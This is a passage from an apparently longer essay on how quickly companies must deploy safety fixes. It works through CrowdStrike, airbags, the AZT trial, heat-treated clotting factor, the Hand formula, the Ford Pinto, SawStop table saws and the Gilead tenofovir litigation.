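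CrowdStrike's earlier successful updates were weaker evidence than they seemed that the new one would work, because none of them had used the part that was broken. Before the release, the company could have cited them to put *p*, the probability that the update would work, close to 1. Even a very high *p* was not enough, because the update went to every customer at once and a failure would disable the whole machine.

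If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1 percent of the affected machines for the first hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Security companies have reason to hurry because attackers exploit a weakness as soon as they learn of it, but an hour's delay would have given them very little extra time. CrowdStrike also couldn't end the harm by withdrawing the update, because many machines were stuck restarting over and over. About 99 percent of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the release.

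CrowdStrike afterwards checked that no other template had the same mismatch. It also added staged deployment, pausing after each stage to collect data, and gave customers more control over when they receive such updates. These were good changes, because the company had assumed that an update was safe to send everywhere if it contained data rather than new code.

### Airbags that killed children

A small first stage of deployment would not have revealed the danger that early airbags posed to children. General Motors sold as many as 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s. Passenger airbags in cars of the 1995 model year, which had the worst record, killed about one child for every 1.9 million years of vehicle use. At that rate, 10,000 cars would have to stay on the road for about 185 years to produce one such death. One unbelted child did die in the General Motors cars, but a single death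 gives little basis for estimating how often to expect another.

*An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags* (Kahane, 2006) explained how airbags could kill people as well as save them. An airbag has less than 50 milliseconds to fill, so it bursts out of the steering wheel or dashboard with great force. Adults sitting back in their seats reach the bag after it has filled, but anyone within two or three inches of the cover is hit while it is still bursting out. Infants in rear-facing seats were always that close, unbelted children slid forward when the driver braked, and short drivers often sat near the wheel.

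Engineers had known since the 1970s, from laboratory simulations, that an airbag could injure a child close to it. They did not know how often a child would be that close. In a 1980 report, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, wrongly predicted that airbags would on balance give small children substantial protection. By the end of 1995 NHTSA had identified 30 people whom airbags had killed in otherwise survivable crashes, and its statistics showed that airbags raised the overall risk of death for children up to about age ten.

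NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009) estimates that airbags had saved 28,244 lives by the start of 2009, and confirms 296 deaths that they caused. But 191 of the 296 were children, and nearly all the people saved were adults. A company that applied the decision rule to all passengers together would have judged the early airbags an excellent fix, which they were for most people. A company has to apply the rule separately to any group that the fix may affect differently, particularly if its members, like these children, cannot choose for themselves.

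The remedy was to remove some of the propellant so that the airbag came out less violently, which manufacturers could do with existing technology. But they doubted that a weaker bag would pass the government's crash test, in which a car with unbelted dummies hit a rigid barrier at 30 miles an hour. NHTSA had set that test when very few Americans wore seat belts. By the mid-1990s nearly every state had a belt law, so protecting unbelted adults at the expense of children made less sense than before.

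In March 1997 the agency allowed a gentler test. It expected weaker bags to prevent 44 percent of airbag deaths among children aged one to twelve, but thought deaths among unbelted adults might rise by between almost nothing and 16 percent. The results were much better than it expected. Kahane compared cars certified under the new test with older models over the same years and found that the rate of child deaths caused by airbags in low-speed crashes was 83 percent lower in the newer cars. Drivers and adult passengers were no more likely to die in the newer cars, to within a few percent.

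NHTSA had a real reason to run tests first, though perhaps it should have acted sooner to protect infants and children. In 1996 nobody knew whether the weaker airbags would protect unbelted adults equally well, and adults made up the great majority of the people whom airbags saved. In the meantime, the agency could tell parents to put children in the back. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* reports that 78 percent of parents in 1996 thought it safe for a child of eight or under to ride in front of an airbag, compared with 18 percent in 2002. A warning like this costs little and can hardly hurt anyone, so a company still testing its fix seldom has a good excuse for not giving one.

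The new design did not make cars already on the road any safer. As late as the year ending in August 2007, the airbag in a 1996 model killed a child.

### When a trial can stop early

Medical researchers have the same problem in the middle of a trial. If the drug seems to work, each further week leaves the comparison group without it, but if the researchers stop too soon, they may recommend a drug that looked better only by chance.

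Checking a trial's results repeatedly makes it easier to mistake luck for a real effect. Researchers commonly accept a result if chance alone would produce one as strong less than 5 percent of the time. If they check five times during a trial and stop at the first result that passes, a useless drug will pass about 14 percent of the time. So they set a stricter threshold for early checks, and one common convention is to stop early only for a difference that chance would produce less than once in a thousand trials. They usually leave the decision to stop to an independent board, because the drug's maker wants it approved and the doctors might treat patients differently if they knew which group was doing better.

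The 1986 trial of AZT, the first drug shown to prolong the lives of people with AIDS, easily passed any such threshold. Time's *A Ray of Hope in the Fight Against Aids* reports that the board knew in mid-September that 16 of the 137 patients on a placebo had died, compared with one of the 145 on AZT. If the drug had made no difference, a gap that large in its favour would appear less than once in 10,000 trials. The board recommended stopping the trial and giving AZT to the placebo group. EBSCO's *AZT Treats People with AIDS* puts the final count at 19 deaths on the placebo and one on AZT, and notes that the plan had been to follow each patient for 24 weeks.

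Stopping the AZT trial early was clearly right, though it left a good deal unknown. Wiki Journal Club's *AZT Trial* gives the average follow-up as four months. Patients on the drug had more nausea and more blood disorders, and a later trial found that a lower dose also worked and was less toxic. An early result can be decisive for the patients in a trial but provide very little evidence about anyone else, and this one did not show when treatment should begin. *A controlled trial of early versus late treatment with zidovudine* (1992) followed people at an earlier stage of infection for more than two years. There were 23 deaths among those who started zidovudine (another name for AZT) at once and 20 among those who waited until they were sicker.

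The size of the trial also matters. The 30 patients in Gilead's short early trial were far too few to reveal a side effect that affects one person in a thousand.

By the standards of the AZT trial, the evidence for the speed cap is only moderately strong. If the cap did nothing, 80 falls would still split at least as unevenly as 50 to 30 about three times in a hundred by chance. A board would not have stopped a drug trial early on such a result. But the scooter trial had run its full course, there is an obvious physical reason why slower scooters should throw fewer riders, and the company could remove the cap with another update if it caused trouble, so it would be too much to demand evidence as strong as the AZT trial's. The managers could usefully follow medical practice by deciding what result will be good enough before they see how much income the cap will cost them.

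### Heat-treated clotting factor

People with haemophilia lack a protein that makes blood clot, usually Factor 8 and sometimes Factor 9. From the 1970s many of them injected concentrates of the missing protein, which manufacturers extracted from plasma pooled from many donors. One infected donor could contaminate a whole batch. The concentrates stopped potentially fatal bleeding but also infected people with hepatitis and later HIV.

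Scientists had known since the 1940s that heat could destroy hepatitis in albumin, another blood product, but most specialists thought it would ruin the clotting proteins. James Smith, a scientist who made concentrates for England's health service, recalled that slight overheating left "insoluble brown toffee". The American manufacturer Cutter, a division of Bayer, had contrary evidence from 1972, when its scientist Shohachi Wada heated dry Factor 9 with added salts and kept almost all of its clotting activity. The heat did not destroy the two test viruses, but Wada would have tried other conditions if the company had allowed him the time.

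Manufacturers had little reason to continue, because they could already sell nearly everything they made. In the middle and late 1970s, Edward Shanbrom, who had developed the first commercial freeze-dried Factor 8, offered them a way to destroy viruses with detergent. He remembered them answering, "We don't have a problem." That may have been wilful blindness or complacency, and we can't tell which from one person's recollection. Detergent later became the most common method.

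The Infected Blood Inquiry criticised British authorities for failing to encourage and fund research into destroying the viruses. It thought such research, using existing technology, would probably have achieved at least partial success against hepatitis by about 1980 or 1981. This finding is about what people should have known. Doubts about whether a fix works are a much weaker excuse for someone who has avoided the research that would resolve them.

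#### The doubts of 1981 to 1984

In October 1980 the German company Behringwerke told a conference in Bonn that it had inactivated hepatitis in Factor 8 by heating it in solution. Other manufacturers then knew that this might be possible, but not whether the claim was true. They could not copy the method directly, since each product contained different impurities and needed its own process. Heating also destroyed part of the Factor 8, so the same plasma treated fewer patients. Some doctors feared that the altered protein would provoke an immune reaction, after which a patient might not respond to any treatment.

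The authorities in Scotland and England had much the same information. Scottish scientists started experiments in September 1981. Their English colleagues spent that year discussing whether to begin and did not start work on heating Factor 8 until 1983, which Smith later described as "our late start".

AIDS made the question urgent from mid-1982, before anyone had identified its cause. The Food and Drug Administration licensed the first American heat-treated Factor 8, made by Hyland, in March 1983. That June, Cutter (1983) told its overseas distributors that nobody had shown heat to be effective for "complete viral inactivation". It added that a competitor's heated product had given test animals hepatitis and that the European claims were undocumented.

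This was a fair description of the evidence on hepatitis. In an internal memo listed by the Infected Blood Inquiry, Cutter acknowledged that every heated product on the market still carried a reduced but significant risk. But "complete" is a demanding standard when the alternative is to do nothing about the virus. Cutter was also working on its own heat treatment. According to a memo written nine days before the letter to distributors, the company was expected to need six to nine months to get approval.

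The decision rule suggests that even these doubts justified less delay than they caused. Suppose a doctor at the start of 1984 thought that heating had an even chance of destroying whatever caused AIDS, and that better evidence was six months away. Suppose also that heating, if it worked, would save two patients a month from infection. Waiting would then lead to six more infections on average. Immediate use would be worse only if, when heating didn't work, the product did more harm than twelve infections before anyone noticed. By the middle of the year, some American patients had used heated products for a year or more with no reports of the feared immune reactions, and four English centres had begun to use them.

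The risk of a shortage was a better reason for caution. When England's Blood Products Laboratory began heating its concentrate, it could supply only 50 to 60 percent of the usual amount. Patients who cannot get any concentrate may bleed to death, so a country with no other source might reasonably have kept some unheated stock in use.

#### After October 1984

The main doubt about whether heating inactivated HIV ended that autumn. In September *The Lancet*, a medical journal, published an article concluding that manufacturers must heat Factor 8 to inactivate the virus. On 26 October the American public health bulletin published Cutter's own results showing that heating worked. A week later scientists at a symposium in Groningen heard that 24 hours at 68°C inactivated the virus. By then at the latest, Cutter had actual knowledge that it possessed a much safer product.

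It had been selling that product in the United States since February 1984. The Advocate's *Bayer found to have sold dangerous blood products overseas* (2003) reports that the company kept selling the unheated version in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Japan, Hong Kong and Argentina until at least mid-1985.

On 10 December 1984 British haemophilia specialists agreed that patients without HIV must receive heated products. Documents that the Infected Blood Inquiry collected show that Jack Wood, a manager at Cutter, wrote the same day that the company should make every effort to sell its unheated stock in Britain, and consider selling it at a reduced price in Eastern Europe only after Britain had switched completely. They also show that on 13 March 1985 Wood told a London doctor that Cutter thought it "prudent" to stop selling unheated concentrate for use in the United Kingdom, and that he asked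 colleagues the same day to find buyers for more than four million units of it in "markets not yet converted".

Cutter Biological told the American regulator that it stopped making and distributing all unheated Factor 8 and Factor 9 on 21 June 1985. That was almost eight months after the October bulletin.

Bayer later insisted that it had acted "responsibly, ethically and humanely", according to CBS News' *Bayer Sold HIV-Risky Meds*. It could at least argue this about the sales between February and October 1984, because Cutter had developed heating to protect against hepatitis and nobody had yet shown that it destroyed HIV. The later sales are very hard to defend. Wood's memos are about how to dispose of stock, whereas managers worried about foreign patients going without treatment would have been discussing how much heated product those patients could get. *Blood money (2014)*, an article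 on research ethics, argues that Cutter thought the inventory too valuable to destroy and misrepresented its own findings.

Cutter was not necessarily worse than its competitors. The New York Times' *2 Paths of Bayer Drug in 80's* (2003) says that three other American-based companies also sold unheated concentrate after they had a heated one, but few of their records are available. In Britain, Cutter offered to exchange hospitals' unheated stock, and most centres accepted. Its treatment of the other markets looks worse because it evidently understood what a responsible seller should do.

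There was also a delay in Britain. Scotland issued only heated Factor 8 from 10 December 1984 and recalled its unheated stock. England's laboratory was still waiting for ovens and did not heat everything it issued until 2 May 1985. It never recalled its unheated stock, and some was still in use until August. Commercial heated concentrate was available, but it cost at least 50 percent more, and many doctors distrusted plasma that American companies had bought from donors.

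The Infected Blood Inquiry found this distrust understandable, but concluded that it excused delay only for a short period into 1985, and that unheated Factor 8 should have been recalled by 31 March at the latest. That date is quite generous, because it allowed for the commercial products being licensed in February and for health authorities having no money left until the new financial year. One district manager had already rejected lack of money as an excuse in December, writing that the authorities should decide to use only heated product first and argue about money afterwards.

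The UK government accepted the Inquiry's general verdict. Its *Government Response to the Infected Blood Inquiry* (2024) attributes more than 3,000 deaths to infected blood, blood products and tissue, and calls them largely avoidable. Heat treatment would have prevented only some of these deaths, because it was unsuitable for whole blood used in transfusions and many people had caught hepatitis or HIV before any manufacturer had a heated product.

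Heated products did not all work equally well, so general confidence in heat treatment was not enough and each process needed its own testing. Armour heated its Factor 8 at 60°C for 30 hours, while Hyland used the same temperature for at least 72. In January 1985, a virologist whom Armour had hired reported that tests had not shown the hoped-for destruction of HIV. Armour withdrew the product in Britain in October 1986, after patients had caught the virus.

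For Factor 9, however, the Inquiry did not find that the unheated version should have been recalled sooner. Scientists feared that heated Factor 9 might cause dangerous blood clots, and the Inquiry accepted that concern as real. The British laboratories tested the heated version on animals before issuing it routinely in the autumn of 1985, and then recalled the unheated version. But the unheated product could still transmit HIV while the tests went on, and commercial heated Factor 9 was available, though with a higher risk of hepatitis. The Inquiry thought that patients should have heard about both risks and made the choice themselves, but it found no evidence that anyone had asked them.

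## How much a company must give up for a safety fix

Even a fix that is certain to work has drawbacks. The scooter company loses trips, and other makers may have to redesign a product, raise its price or make it heavier. Lawyers arguing about how much of this a company must accept still use terms from two American shipping cases.

### Tugs without radios

In March 1928 the tugs Montrose and Hooper were each towing three barges of coal up the coast to New York. Around midnight on the 8th, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale rose the next day, and each tug lost a barge. The weather bureau at Arlington had broadcast a forecast of strengthening winds on the evening of the 8th, but neither tug received it. The captains' own radios were broken, and the tugs' owner had not supplied any.

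Only one line equipped its tugs with radios, but Judge Learned Hand (1932), in *The T.J. Hooper*, did not accept the trade's usual practice as a defence. He agreed that reasonable care is usually what careful people in a trade already do, but he thought that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. A radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and a tug towing half a mile of barges had no other way to learn of such dangers. The master of the Montrose said he would have taken shelter if he had heard the forecast.

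Hand's general statement goes further than the case required. Some tugs had radios and some did not, so the trade had no settled custom, and Hand could easily say that the owners who had installed them were right and the others "too slack". So a company that adopts a fix early makes it harder for competitors to defend themselves, which may explain some of what happened later with table saws.

### The Hand formula

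In January 1944 the barge Anna C broke loose from a Manhattan pier after a tug's crew handled the mooring lines carelessly. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull. Two tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, whose job was to look after it, had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. The barge sank with its cargo of flour, and its owner sued.

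The tug companies replied that the owner had been careless too. Hand wrote the opinion in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), and he made the answer depend on the probability *P* that an unattended barge breaks away, the loss *L* if it does, and the burden *B* of preventing that loss. The owner must take the precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*

If leaving a barge unattended for a day carries a one in a thousand chance of a $50,000 loss, the owner should be willing to spend up to $50 a day to keep someone aboard.

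Those figures are invented, because Hand did not use any. He reasoned that accidents were likely in a crowded wartime harbour where tugs were constantly moving barges, so a bargee should be aboard during working hours. The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand left open whether a bargee should also be aboard at night, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The burden therefore includes people's freedom and convenience as well as money.

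### The formula for a delay

Hand compared taking a precaution with not taking it. A company that delays a fix intends to deploy it eventually, so the right comparison is between acting now and acting later. Suppose the fix costs *B*₁ if the company acts now and *B*₂ if it waits, and that *n* people will suffer a preventable injury because of the delay, with an average loss of *L*. Waiting is unreasonable if

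*B*₁ − *B*₂ < *n* × *L*

Costs that the company will pay whether or not it delays, such as the engineers' work on the speed cap, don't count. By waiting a year, the scooter company keeps only the income from trips that riders would not have taken with the cap in place. If the charging plan brings in $10 a month from each of 50,000 scooters, and the cap would reduce trips and income by 8 percent, the company keeps $480,000 over the year. At 40 falls a month, the delay injures 480 riders, so the company gains $1,000 for each injured rider. Treatment and lost work for a broken wrist can easily cost more than that.

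The cap's burden on riders also counts. If the average rider would pay $2 a month to avoid the cap, a year without it is worth another $1.2 million to riders, which raises the gain to $3,500 for each injury. That makes the case closer, though less so if riders can turn the cap off.

When the fix is a physical part, each unit needs its own, so the maker saves the full price of the part on every unit it sells during the delay. But those units may keep injuring people for years after the delay ends, and *n* has to include these later injuries. For example, a one-year delay in fitting a part to a machine that lasts ten years can cause ten years of injuries.

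### When is a design defective?

The Hand formula tests conduct, so strict liability for a design needs its own test. *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (Tamura, 1981) summarised two tests for a defective design that the California Supreme Court set out in 1978. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, which California calls risk-benefit, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The jury considers how grave and likely the danger is, whether a safer design is feasible, what that design would cost, and what drawbacks it would have for the product and the consumer.

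The risk-utility test is close to the Hand formula, but California makes it easier for the plaintiff to win. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury may also judge the design with hindsight.

Consumer expectations are a poor guide when buyers do not know how safe a product could be. Omar could hardly have expected his scooter to have a speed cap he had never heard of. Expectations also rise as a fix spreads. If every other scooter had a cap, Omar could reasonably have expected one.

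Under the *Restatement*, the plaintiff's alternative design must be reasonable as well as safer. For example, a scooter limited to walking pace would prevent most falls but be nearly useless. Courts often let the jury decide whether an alternative is reasonable. Lawyers Weekly's *Products liability* (2026) describes an appeal from the same year in which a lower court had rejected design claims, citing an expert's acknowledgement that the system once had a barrier that was later removed. The appeal judges read the expert's testimony differently and sent the claims back, because a jury could find that a reasonable alternative would have prevented or reduced the injuries.

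Makers may also raise a "state of the art" defence, but they use the phrase in two ways. In Grimshaw's case, Ford used it to mean what American car makers usually did, and wanted the jury to consider that. Tamura held that the judge was right to refuse, because in California an industry's custom is irrelevant to whether a product is defective. The phrase can also mean the safest design that was technically possible at the time. In that sense, the defence would help the company more against Ruth than against Omar, who bought his scooter after the trial.

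Plaintiffs now allege alternative designs for chatbots too, but the best-known dispute over a cheap fix is still about a car.

### The Ford Pinto memo

According to the popular story, Ford calculated that compensating burned Pinto drivers would cost less than spending $11 a car to protect them. The figures come from a 1973 memo by two Ford employees, Grush and Saunby.

| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
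|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.00 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.06 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.47 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.53 million |
| Changes to cars and light trucks | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.50 million |

Ford wrote the memo for NHTSA, the road safety regulator, to oppose a proposed rule on fuel leaks from vehicles that roll over. It was not about whether to fix the Pinto, whose notorious weakness was in rear-end collisions, and it covered a year's sales of cars and light trucks by every manufacturer in the United States. Schlossberger's $11 figure for the shield seems to come from this memo, but according to Tamura, a shield for the Pinto's tank would have cost $2.35.

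Ford took its figure of $200,000 per life from NHTSA, which had calculated it mainly from lost earnings and included only $10,000 for the victim's pain and suffering. If Ford had valued a life at about $690,000 and left everything else unchanged, the benefits of the changes would have equalled their costs. That is roughly $5 million in today's money, and American regulators now use values above $10 million, so the benefits would exceed the costs in a similar calculation today.

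In *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), the law professor Gary Schwartz corrected much of the story. He explained the memo's purpose and argued that the Pinto was about as safe overall as other small cars of its time, though he accepted that it had a worse record for deaths in rear-end fires. Anderson's *Road Kill* (2000) attributes 27 deaths to fires in the Pinto's fuel tank.

### What the Pinto jury heard

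In May 1972, Lilly Gray's six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and a Ford Galaxie hit it from behind at between 28 and 37 miles an hour. The Pinto burst into flames. Gray died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns. The Grush-Saunby memo had not yet been written at the time of the crash, and the judge did not let the jury see it at trial.

The jury heard plenty of other evidence. Ford wanted a car that weighed no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. The styling left only 9 or 10 inches of crushable space behind the rear axle, where the fuel tank was, and exposed bolts in front of the tank could puncture it. The tank leaked in crash tests at 21 miles an hour. Changes costing $15.30 a car would have protected it when a Ford Galaxie hit the car from behind at 34 to 38 miles an hour. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who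 had been in charge of crash testing, testified that top management knew about the danger and the cheap remedies and went ahead to save money.

The jury also saw a report more relevant to delay than the famous memo. In April 1971, Ford engineers considered protecting fuel tanks with a rubber "flak suit" or an internal bladder, at $4 to $8 a car, to meet an expected federal standard. They recommended waiting until 1976. In the passage Tamura quotes, the saving from waiting is $10.9 million for 1974 and 1975, but elsewhere in the opinion it is $20.9 million.

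With the values in the Grush-Saunby memo, and one serious injury for every death, a saving of $10.9 million equals about 41 deaths and 41 injuries. The larger figure equals about 78 of each. Under the delay formula, Ford should have fitted the parts sooner if it expected the delay to cause more burn deaths and injuries than that. The quoted passage contains no estimate of either. The engineers had one respectable reason to wait, since further development might make the part cheaper or unnecessary. But they could not judge whether the wait was worthwhile without estimating how many people it would hurt.

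The jury used only the consumer-expectations test to decide whether the Pinto was defective. The judge did not explain the risk-utility test because the California Supreme Court had announced it only about two weeks before the jury got the case. The evidence about costs mattered mainly to punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. The jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages and about $2.5 million in compensation. The trial judge ordered a new trial unless Grimshaw accepted punitive damages of $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld the lower figure. Horvitz & Levy's *L.A. Times Story Mangles the Facts on Punitive Damages* (2010) corrects a newspaper's claim that the appeal court had ordered Ford to pay the full $125 million.

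Tamura described the evidence in the light most favourable to the winning side, as appeal judges normally do, so the opinion is not a neutral history. The corrected story still reflects rather badly on Ford, because the evidence allowed the jury to conclude that managers knew about cheap ways to prevent fires and put them off to save money.

### Do jurors punish companies for weighing costs?

In a study published in 2000, the economist W. Kip Viscusi gave several hundred people who were eligible for jury service a written account of a car maker that had decided against a safety improvement. In some versions, the company had first compared the cost of the improvement with the value of the lives it would save. Participants tended to punish the company more heavily in those versions. They also tended to set a larger award against a company that had put a higher value on life.

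That last result is perverse, because a company that values life more highly will pay for more safety. The participants may have used the company's figure as a starting point for their own. If real jurors do the same, managers have a reason not to estimate injuries, or at least not to record their estimates. They would then be less able to tell when a delay is unreasonable.

But a written account is a poor substitute for the six-month trial in Grimshaw's case, and the participants may have had a good reason for some of their severity. A company that estimated the deaths and went ahead cannot say that it overlooked them. Jurors may reasonably punish a company for knowingly leaving people in danger, but they would be wrong to punish it for comparing the cost of a fix with the harm it would prevent, because the Hand formula requires that comparison.

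### A table saw that stops

A table saw's spinning blade sticks up through a flat surface, and the user pushes the wood towards it. In 1999 Stephen Gass developed SawStop, a system that stops the blade immediately when it touches flesh and pulls it below the table. Gass showed the system to several large manufacturers, including Ryobi in 2000. More than a decade later, no major manufacturer had adopted it.

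Carlos Osorio was working for a flooring contractor in 2005 when his hand slipped into the blade of a Ryobi saw that his employer had bought for $179. Osorio sued, and Gass testified that the brake would have added less than $150 to the price. According to Torruella (2011) in *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc*, Osorio alleged that manufacturers had not adopted the brake because they understood that if one of them did, the others would be more exposed to lawsuits. The allegation is plausible after the tug case, where one line's radios counted against everyone else, but the appeal court did not decide whether it was true.

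Ryobi had other reasons that did not depend on any such understanding. The brake would make a small saw heavier, larger and more expensive, and wet wood could set it off by mistake. Ryobi also doubted whether a light saw could absorb the force of stopping the blade. The jury heard all this and awarded $1.5 million. It found Osorio 35 percent at fault, but this did not reduce the award because the jury had also found Ryobi liable for breach of warranty, which in Massachusetts is much like strict liability.

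On appeal, Ryobi argued that Osorio was really attacking every cheap, portable saw. Courts have generally refused to find a whole category of product defective. One rejected a claim that a Volkswagen microbus was defective because it protected its occupants less well than an ordinary car. Torruella replied that such claims usually fail because the plaintiff proposes no alternative design, whereas Osorio had proposed one and both sides had debated it at length. The jury was entitled to decide whether the saw should have used that design.

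Law360's *An Unreasonable Example Of Reasonable Alternative Design* (2011) asks whether manufacturers must now build the safest possible product, and whether an inventor can create a market by testifying as an expert. The verdict does not require the safest possible product, because Massachusetts juries still balance safety against cost and weight. The second concern is more serious, because Gass stood to gain if manufacturers had to buy the brake. The jury therefore had good reason to treat his $150 estimate with caution.

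#### Was the brake worth its price?

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates consumer goods in the United States, later published its own estimates in *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023). It estimated that each year about 559 people need medical treatment for every 100,000 bench saws, the small portable kind that Osorio used, and that the injuries cost an average of $3,503 per saw over its ten-year life. The agency assumed that a brake would prevent 90 percent of this cost, or $3,153. It put the total cost of the brake at $338 to $1,210 per saw, including replacement parts and the loss to people who could no longer afford a saw.

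With these figures, the brake easily passes the Hand formula, even at the highest cost. Makers were selling about 517,000 bench saws a year. If they delayed the brake by a year, the figures suggest that users of that year's saws would suffer nearly 29,000 injuries over the following decade. A brake would prevent most of those injuries or make them less severe.

This result is less certain than it looks. About 69 percent of the injury costs are for pain and suffering, which CPSC estimated from jury awards. If that share also holds for bench saws, medical bills and lost work account for only about $980 of the $3,153, which falls between the low and high estimates of the brake's cost. The agency's evidence about existing safety devices also conflicts. In a 2017 study, the agency found that saws without the latest blade guards were about seven times as likely to injure someone, yet the number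 of injuries did not fall as the new guards spread. If the guards work, fewer injuries remain for the brake to prevent.

The manufacturers and Gass also disagreed about the cost of redesign. The manufacturers' trade association estimated $2 million to $10 million per company, while Gass said SawStop had spent about $200,000 on tooling for its first large saw and $700,000 for its first bench saw. A court that applies the Hand formula usually has to choose between estimates like these, which come from parties with a stake in the outcome.

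#### Patents and the abandoned rule

SawStop's patents made it harder for competitors to adopt the brake. When Bosch sold a saw with its own flesh-detecting system, SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission, which found that Bosch had infringed two patents and, in January 2017, barred imports of the saw. SawStop was at least selling the fix itself, unlike a company that buys a patent and shelves it. But by 2023 its cheapest saw cost $900, while other makers' bench saws started at around $130, so many buyers who might have chosen Bosch's saw could not realistically afford SawStop's.

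A patent also affects how much a court should expect of competitors. A competitor has a good excuse for leaving out the fix if it asked for a licence and the owner refused or demanded an enormous fee, but not if it never seriously tried to get one.

Gass and his colleagues asked CPSC in 2003 to require such protection on all table saws. The agency proposed a rule in 2017 and revised it in 2023. The rule would have barred saws from cutting more than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe moving towards the blade at one metre a second. Although the agency thought the benefits far exceeded the costs, it would have given manufacturers 36 months to comply because they needed time to develop or license a system. Such rules ordinarily take effect within 180 days.

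Opponents feared that the rule would give SawStop's owner a monopoly. The agency itself expected the cheapest saws to more than double in price, to $400 or more, and thought sales might fall by 17 to 50 percent. Some people would then keep an old saw or use a more dangerous tool.

Under new leadership, CPSC abandoned the proposal. When it announced the decision in August 2025, its acting chairman, Peter Feldman, said it would not spend resources on rules that reduce consumer choice or give foreign competitors an unfair advantage. CPSC formally withdrew the proposal on 29 September (Federal Register, 2025), and any future rule would need a new proposal. The National Consumers League, which supports the standard, puts the number of table saw injuries at 54,850 a year, including 4,000 amputations, according to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety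 standards’*. Because there is no rule, American manufacturers can still sell saws without the brake, but an injured user can argue, as Osorio did, that the design is defective.

### Should anyone put a price on a hand?

Many people think that a company should not make these calculations at all. CPSC's figures imply an average loss of about $80,650 per table-saw injury, but few people would agree to an amputation for that amount. Weighing a burned child against a $15.30 set of car parts also seems to treat the child as something Ford could buy.

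The usual defense of putting a dollar value on injuries is that every maker has to stop adding protection at some point. A Pinto with its tank above the axle would have been safe in a rear impact at 50 miles an hour, but another car could have hit it at 70. A company that refuses to value injuries still decides how much to spend on preventing them, and it is more likely to spend the money where it does less good. The value can represent what people would pay to remove a small risk, such as the roughly one in eighteen chance that a bench saw will injure somebody during its ten-year life, rather than the price of a particular person's hand.

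This reply is convincing when the person who saves the money also understands the risk and bears it. A hobbyist who buys a cheap saw for a home workshop may be in that position. Osorio was not, because his employer chose the saw and saved the money. Nor was Grimshaw in the Ford case, because he was a passenger in someone else's car. A company can still compare costs and injuries in such cases, but it cannot defend a low value for the injuries by saying that the victims accepted it.

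It is much worse for a company to weigh the cost of a fix against the damages it expects to pay than against all the harm the fix would prevent. Many injured people never sue, and others cannot prove what caused their injury. If only one in ten recovers full compensation and the rest recover nothing, a company that counts only the damages it pays will ignore nine-tenths of the harm. Under the Hand formula, the company must count all of it, including injuries to people who never sue.

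## Must a company replace a product that is not defective?

Osorio could argue that the Ryobi saw was defective. About 24,000 people who had taken an HIV drug made by Gilead sued in California without claiming that the drug was defective. They argued only that Gilead should have brought out a safer drug sooner. They won in the Court of Appeal in January 2024 but lost in the California Supreme Court on 3 August 2026, by six votes to one.

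### Two forms of one drug

Tenofovir is powerful against HIV, but it does not work when swallowed and can quickly damage the kidneys when injected. Gilead developed modified forms that patients could take by mouth. The FDA approved one, TDF, in October 2001. TDF has helped save many lives, but it can harm the kidneys, bones and teeth. The patients who sued say that the other form, TAF, is more stable in the body, so a lower dose works as well with less harm.

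One month after TDF was approved, Gilead applied to test TAF on people. In a 14-day trial, 20 people took TAF and 10 took TDF. In 2004 the company announced that it had stopped work on TAF because the drug did not seem different enough from TDF. Gilead resumed work on TAF in 2010, ran its first large trial of the drug in 2013 and got approval in November 2015. Its patent on TDF expired in 2017.

The patients say that Gilead knew by 2004 that TAF was safer and could have sold it as early as 2006. They say the company feared that TAF would take sales from TDF, so it waited until generic TDF was close to reaching the market and then moved patients to TAF, which had a later patent. Gilead took in $101.8 billion from tenofovir-based HIV drugs between 2001 and 2021, more than half of it from drugs containing TAF.

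Gilead replies that it could not have learned from 30 people in two weeks that TAF was safer. It says it would have gone "all-in" on TAF if the drug had shown a meaningful improvement, because it expected a superior drug to attract new patients and bring in an extra $1 billion between 2008 and 2013. If TAF was no better, Gilead argues, it would only have taken sales from TDF. The company says it returned to TAF because people with HIV were living longer, and older patients are more prone to bone loss and kidney problems.

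This reply is coherent, but if TAF had no advantage, it is hard to see why many doctors would have switched their patients to it. The 2013 clinical trial produced substantial evidence that TAF was easier on the kidneys and bones, as Gilead accepted. But that does not show that anyone knew this in 2004. No court has decided which account is true, because Gilead won without a trial.

The patients did not claim that TDF was defective or that Gilead should have withdrawn it, and they accepted that some patients and doctors prefer it. Justice Groban, writing for the Supreme Court's majority, treats this as a concession that TDF is not defective. Justice Goldman, writing for the Court of Appeal, had noted that the decision not to allege a defect was tactical. The patients feared that federal law would override any claim that an FDA-approved drug was defective, so they built a case that did not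 require proving a defect.

### The duty that the Court of Appeal recognised

Gilead said the patients wanted a "duty to innovate". Goldman agreed that an endless obligation to look for better products would be unworkable, but he thought the patients were asking for much less. The duty he recognised applies only to a company that already sells one drug, has invented an alternative, and actually knows that the alternative is safer and at least as effective. Such a company must take reasonable care towards users of the old drug when it decides what to do with the new one, but it may still wait if it has a good reason. A rival that had never sold the old drug, TDF, would not owe TDF users this duty, because it had not exposed them to the drug's side effects.

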